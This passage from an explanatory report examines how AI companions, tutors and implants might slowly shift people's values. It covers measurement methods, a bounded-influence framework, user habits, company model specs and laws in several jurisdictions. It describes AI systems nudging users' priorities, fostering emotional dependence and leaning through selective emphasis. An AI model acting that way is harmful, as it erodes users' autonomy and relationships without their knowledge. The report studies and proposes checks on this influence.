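| 20 | 0.128 | 4.0 | 98% |

Larger surveys would help. With about 3,800 people in each, researchers would have an 80% chance of finding the shift after ten years. To have the same chance after one year, they would need about 380,000. But a large sample can't correct errors that affect everyone. If a survey moved from home interviews to online forms and people answered 0.06 points differently online, the result would look just like a change in values.

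Comparing age groups makes the change much easier to see. After ten years, about 320 of the 2,000 respondents would have had the new schooling. They would differ by 0.4 points from people of the same ages in the first survey, five times the standard error of 0.079. But they would also have grown up with different parents, jobs and politics. After decades of data, researchers still disagree about why the post-war generations in Inglehart's surveys differed from their elders.

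Trials deal with both problems by assigning people at random and measuring them more than once. Velez and colleagues had final answers from 2,566 people and a standard error of 0.018, which would have been about 0.040 without any earlier information about these people. Most of that reduction probably came from knowing people's earlier opinions, which let the researchers adjust for the large differences that already existed between them.

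People who detect a change still have to judge whether it matters. Velez and colleagues estimate that eight weeks of hidden persuasion would shift a vote on basic income by about 1 percentage point, an amount they couldn't distinguish from zero. They say effects of that size could matter in a close election. A fall of 0.1 points in how much people value caring for friends would be more worrying if those people had also stopped visiting friends in hospital.

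### When everyone uses AI

Researchers are losing their best comparison group for AI users, which is people who don't use AI. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The remaining non-users will increasingly be people with a particular reason to avoid AI, and they live among people who use it. If AI led users to value achievement more, and non-users picked up the same change from their colleagues, comparing the two groups would show no effect.

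Trials can still compare different kinds of AI, as Kirk and colleagues did with friendly and cold versions, but they can't detect effects that all the versions share. Researchers could also ask some regular users to stop for a few months. But if AI had changed their values in a lasting way, stopping wouldn't change them back, and researchers would see no difference between those who stopped and those who didn't. The school restrictions in New York and Los Angeles allow another comparison, but only of AI use at school, and neither city is typical.

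People's own reports are a poor substitute for measuring whether they have changed. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 22% of users said they had felt manipulated while using a language model. But the writing experiments suggest that many people whose opinions shifted would not report feeling manipulated, and some who do report it may have resisted the influence.

### When "friend" means something else

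Teenagers in 2046 might rate loyalty to friends as highly as teenagers do in 2026 but count chatbots as friends, and a survey would miss the difference. A survey could also show a change in values that hadn't happened. If "friend" came to cover any chatbot, people might rate friends as less important while caring just as much about the humans close to them.

Rewriting the question would solve this but break the comparison with earlier answers. Researchers could instead keep the old question and add concrete ones, such as whether a person would give up a weekend to help a friend move house, and which friend they had in mind. They would need to start soon, because they can't find out later what teenagers in 2026 meant by their answers at the time.

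### When each generation starts from a new normal

Ecologists use the term "shifting baseline" when people treat the conditions they first knew as normal and measure losses from there. The same could happen with values. Suppose the importance people place on friendship falls by 0.3 points each generation, from 5.0 to 4.1 over three generations. Each generation would live through a fall of 0.3, and hardly anyone would have seen the whole 0.9.

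Comparing herself with others wouldn't help Maria much either. If values spread through families and friends, as Lopez-Lopez and colleagues expect standards of evidence to do, she would seem quite typical of the people around her.

A long series of surveys could show the full decline in how much people value friendship, but people in 2100 might still not mind. They might conclude from their great-grandparents' answers that people used to overvalue friendship, much as many people now think earlier generations overvalued obedience. They could be right, but to judge, they would need to know what those friendships were like. They could learn more about that from diaries, novels and older relatives than from survey scores.

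### What a monitoring programme would need

A programme that could detect slow change would have to combine several methods. It would follow the same people for decades, add school-leavers every year, and ask what people do for each other as well as what they value. With participants' permission, it would link their answers to records of how they use AI, which would require companies to cooperate. It would also randomly assign some participants a different version of an AI, so that researchers could identify its effects. Auditors would archive each model's answers to a fixed set of questions. Someone independent of the companies would have to hold the data and decide beforehand how large a change should trigger an investigation.

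Parts of this exist in 2026. The European Values Study began new fieldwork alongside the World Values Survey in December 2025 and is continuing in other countries through 2026, according to its *Survey 2026*. The British team for the World Values Survey has a £1 million grant for its next wave, a rough indication of what one country's survey costs. The World Values Survey lets national teams add up to 40 questions, so they could ask about AI use without setting up a new survey.

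Velez and colleagues also cite the AI Trials Observatory, a regularly updated review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. A similar review of AI's effects on people's values would be useful, but very few trials have studied this so far.

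## Could people reverse a change they did not choose?

To reverse a change in their values, people need to notice it, have a reason to question it, have a real alternative to return to, and have the power to act. Some small, recent effects of AI seem easy to reverse. There is much less evidence about slow ones, and no law in force in late 2026 deals directly with slow, unintended value change.

### What each route can take away

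An AI companion can be easy to delete, but using it can leave a person without friends to return to. Leo, the man who stopped wanting close friends after two years with an AI companion, could change his mind and delete the app tomorrow. But his old friends may be spending their evenings with other people by then, and he would have to make new friends while out of practice.

Automated education is more likely to remove the reason to question a change, because pupils taught by AI from the start have no earlier values to compare with their own. If all of a girl's classmates had the same AI tutor, she might not meet anyone whose outlook made her question hers.

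Dependence weakens people's ability to act, including their ability to make up their own minds. Someone who asks a chatbot about every hard choice may also ask it whether they rely on it too much. The answer could be excellent, but they would have had little practice at judging such advice.

A merger could hide the change, because an implant might supply some of the feelings and reasons that Maria would use to judge it. She would also need a surgeon to remove it, and her brain might have adapted to it.

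### Does stopping help?

Some effects wear off without any effort. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's priorities had largely returned to normal by the next dilemma. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, five minutes with a stranger made people much more willing to choose human company.

For longer-lasting habits, the best evidence comes from social media. Kanwal and Tran cite a trial in which the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants became less politically polarised, reported greater well-being and spent more time with friends and family. They still used Facebook less after the payments ended.

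So a break can weaken a habit and give people time for the alternative. But the trial did not measure values, and it included only people willing to stop for about $100 or less. People who most need a break from an AI companion might refuse such an offer.

### Limiting how far an AI can move someone

Developers could also limit an AI's influence in advance, so that people have less to undo. Kanwal and Tran, who call their version of this idea Constructive Alignment, argue that AI can't avoid affecting what people want, so developers should keep that influence within limits.

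They use "preferences" broadly to cover four layers that can conflict: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. On a Sunday evening, Maria may want to watch television, plan to finish a report, think of herself as a reliable colleague and value her relationship. An AI that learned only from her clicks would learn mostly about her wish to watch television.

Their model extends the one by Carroll and colleagues. It separates the person's beliefs b from their preferences θ, and adds the interaction structure m, which is how the product presents information and asks for input. If x is the state of the world and a is the AI's action, the probability of what happens next is

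P(next x, next θ, next b | x, θ, b, a, m).

Separating the AI's actions (a) from the structure around them (m) helps to show who is responsible for an influence. Training shapes the actions, while designers and institutions choose the structure. For example, a company could train its chatbot never to flatter anyone and still have the app send lonely users a notification every evening.

The AI then tries to improve the person's well-being, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

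| Condition | What it requires | What the AI might do for Maria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner coherence | Not setting the layers against each other | Point out that overtime to support her family would leave little time for them |
| Reflective endorsement | Acting in ways she won't later reject | Draft a message to her partner that she will still stand by next year |
| Bounded influence | Keeping her preferences close to where they would otherwise have been | Avoid making her steadily more ambitious |
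| Epistemic integrity | Not adding to factual errors behind her preferences | Correct her belief that her partner couldn't find work in the new city |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keeping options open when it is unclear what she wants | Suggest a trial period before she sells her flat |

Leo's case suggests that protecting his old values depends largely on bounded influence. Coherence doesn't protect them if his wants, goals, identity and values all move towards solitude together, because they still fit one another. Reflective endorsement doesn't protect them either, because Kanwal and Tran apply it from the person's final point of view, and Leo is now glad not to need friends.

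Bounded influence compares a person's expected preferences with the AI to those under a baseline, such as having no AI. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the condition sets two limits:

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

Maria's implant lowered her score for caring by 0.02 points a month. If her score would otherwise have stayed the same and the first limit, δ, is 0.3, she reaches that limit after 15 months. The second limit also accounts for how long a change lasts. By month 15 she has used 0.02 × (1 + 2 + … + 15), or 2.4, of the budget B. A constant gap of 0.1 would use the same amount in 24 months.

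The formula has two weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on speed, but Δ measures the total distance from the baseline, so an AI could move Maria by 0.29 points in a day and still comply. To limit speed, they would need to cap how much Δ grows at each step. The formula also compares averages, so an AI that was equally likely to raise or lower her score by a full point would pass, because its average effect would be zero.

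### Who would set the limits and check them?

Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open how large the limits should be, which baseline to use and how to measure preferences. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline in education. They also accept that "no AI" is a bad baseline for someone with an addiction, because an AI that helped them stop drinking would then count as an unwanted influence.

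If users set the limits, we again have to ask which self should decide. A company has a financial interest in loose limits. A regulator has less to gain from keeping Leo online, but would have some power over what he may come to value.

Checking the limits is just as awkward. An assistant that constantly estimated Maria's values would have to watch her closely. Kanwal and Tran also stress that asking people about their preferences can help create those preferences. If an assistant asked Maria every month whether her relationship still mattered to her, the question might make her start to doubt that it did.

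Testing products in randomised trials would be less intrusive than monitoring every user. Trials would miss people who react unusually, but they would show which products to investigate. Kanwal and Tran suggest stricter requirements for systems that persist, adapt to the user or have great influence, so an AI companion would need more testing than a translation tool.

### Habits that could catch a change in time

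Lopez-Lopez and colleagues identify four points at which users could regain some control. Before a conversation, they can decide whether the AI is acting as a tool, an adviser or a friend. If they become very confident during the conversation, they can ask for the strongest counterargument or for the same content in another style. If they keep asking the same question over days and weeks, they can take that as a signal to stop or look more widely. Before acting on the result, they can check an independent source and wait if the stakes are high.

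For Maria, the last rule might mean waiting overnight and showing a message to a friend before she sends it to her partner, which could well prevent some regrets. Only the third of the four rules targets slow change, and its warning signs concern how people ask questions and how certain they feel, not what they care about. A weakness of the second rule is that the same AI supplies the counterargument.

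Lopez-Lopez and colleagues report no tests of these habits. They propose measuring whether people check more claims and judge their own confidence better, and whether any benefit lasts with repeated use. The nearest evidence is the experiments on warnings about AI persuasion, which had mixed results.

Companies have also built some of this into their products. In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions, and that it should help people think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend instead of giving them an answer.

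An assistant that asks questions before it gives advice could protect people's judgement, but it can still influence them. Teng and colleagues' questioning chatbot and Rahman and colleagues' "thinking partner" both influenced the people who used them.

People may also dislike safeguards that slow them down. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions about food with the help of a simulated AI. People followed bad advice less often when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so training AI systems on such ratings could remove the safeguard.

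### What the law covers in late 2026

New York requires companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $15,000 a day, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) dates the notice rule to November 5, 2025. Leo always knew he was talking to software, so he would have learned nothing new from the notices. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so it may not cover some general chatbots that people use for company.

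California's first companion law has similar rules on suicide and disclosure. It also requires companions to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). Like New York's law, it addresses immediate dangers but does little about slow change.

A second California law goes much further for children. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in September 2026 and that it is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after receiving tips from ChatGPT. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets out the duties that begin in July 2027. By default, a child's companion chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications, and it must limit use to an hour at a time and two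 hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, though the memory rule is looser from age 16. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or claiming a special understanding of the child.

In Kanwal and Tran's terms, this law regulates both the AI's actions and the structure around them. It could prevent some slow change by reducing contact with the AI. But companies have to assess only certain harms, and psychological harm counts only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable. If a girl gradually lost interest in her friends without being unhappy, that would probably not count. Adults get these protections only if a company applies them to everyone instead of determining users' ages.

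China's rules, in force since July 15, 2026, come closest to covering slow change in adults. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that providers must not cater excessively to users, make them emotionally dependent, damage their real relationships or design a service to replace real social contact. When a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly.

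These rules could apply to Leo's companion even if it never told him anything dangerous. But they concern dependence and relationships, so they wouldn't cover a chatbot that made people more ambitious without making them dependent. They also exclude educational services. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the required safety assessments don't score dependence separately, so a regulator might not notice it rising.

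Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies whether or not the distortion is intended, but only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The Act's preamble also mentions harms that build up over time.

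A companion that exploited children's loneliness for years might therefore break European law. Ordinary drift would be much harder to challenge. If a chatbot gave slightly more space to careers than to relationships, a user would struggle to show that this was a manipulative technique, that it had changed a particular decision and that harm had followed.

### What companies tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (published January 2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 version) both tell models to respect users' choices and avoid manipulating them, though they differ in emphasis. Anthropic's constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who relies on Claude for emotional support may also need help finding other people to turn to. The constitution also counts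 influence as a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing it.

OpenAI puts more weight on neutrality. Its document forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis or omission. It also tells the model to support people's ties with the wider world, even if they see the model as a companion.

Anthropic's disclosure test works better for deliberate influence than for drift, because a model can't disclose an influence that nobody has detected. OpenAI's rule addresses selective emphasis, the likelier cause of drift, but a model could appear to follow the rule in every reply and still lean slightly one way over thousands of them. Neither document sets a measurable limit on how far users' values may move. The companies also write, interpret and revise these rules themselves.

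### Safeguards that people can't build alone

People can leave an AI more easily if they have somewhere else to go. When China's rules took effect, the two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, closed the personas users had created. Just Security reports that Doubao's owner, ByteDance, sent its users to Maoxiang, another companion app it owns.

Even competing companies may not offer a real alternative. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's priorities in the same direction. Schools and users would need providers whose models influence priorities in different ways, and independent tests could check for this.

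China's rules also let users copy and delete their chat history. Copying it could make switching assistants easier, but Leo might do better to leave it behind. A new assistant would then start without what the old one had learned about him, which would have a similar effect to the faster updating that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

Schools and communities that use little AI would preserve other ways of living that people could return to. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that one of the state's new laws lets families opt out of school laptops. A family that opts out alone may isolate its child, so opting out probably works better in groups. Amish communities, for instance, decide together which technologies to accept.

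Such groups can limit their own children's choices, too. In 1972, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the court had not considered what each child wanted. A school without AI would raise a similar problem if its pupils could never find out what they were missing.

People need a right to have an implant removed if they feel it is changing them. They also need a right to keep it, as did the woman who suffered lasting distress after losing her seizure-prediction device. That right is of little use if nobody maintains the device. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that the American company Second Sight had stopped supporting its retinal implants, leaving more than 350 people with obsolete devices in their eyes. People whose implants affected their mood or judgement would also need a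 right to refuse updates. Going back to an earlier version of the software might not restore Maria's earlier values if her brain had already adapted.

### When protection becomes control

All these safeguards give somebody power over how other people's values develop. Suppose a government in 1955 had limited how far television could move young people's values away from their parents'. The limit might have slowed the acceptance of women's careers or interracial marriage, and the government could have described it as protecting the young from manipulation.

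China's rules combine protection with control. They forbid providers to make users dependent, but they also forbid content that violates "socialist core values" and require training data to comply with those values. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compares a draft of the rules with American law in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026). Xin argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool, leaves users to decide what relationship they want with it, and steps in only for extreme cases such as suicide, while China's approach recognises that users are vulnerable and deliberately builds values into the technology.

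Protection can also require surveillance. The draft rules would have required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026). The final rules still require providers to act when someone shows signs of excessive dependence, so providers have to look for those signs. Records of which users are lonely and what they are attached to would be useful to advertisers or the police.

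Protections can also hurt the people they are meant for. Just Security reports that Chinese users had ten days' notice before the personas closed. Some mourned personas modelled on dead relatives, and others were angry at losing a companion they had come to see as a lover. Some parents were relieved. In California, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed a separate law on "addictive" social media. According to Lecher, the group warned that the law would in effect ban under-16s from social media and cut them off from "essential information and experiences".

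The objection is strongest against rules that name the values people should have. A right to leave a service, or to see independent tests of its effects, doesn't require a government to decide whether Leo should want friends. These weaker rules would do little for someone who no longer wants to leave, so there is a case for stricter limits on products that tests show are changing many people's values, especially children's. Those limits should be easy to undo. If they expired after a few years unless legislators renewed them, people whose values had changed for good reasons would have a regular chance to end the limits.
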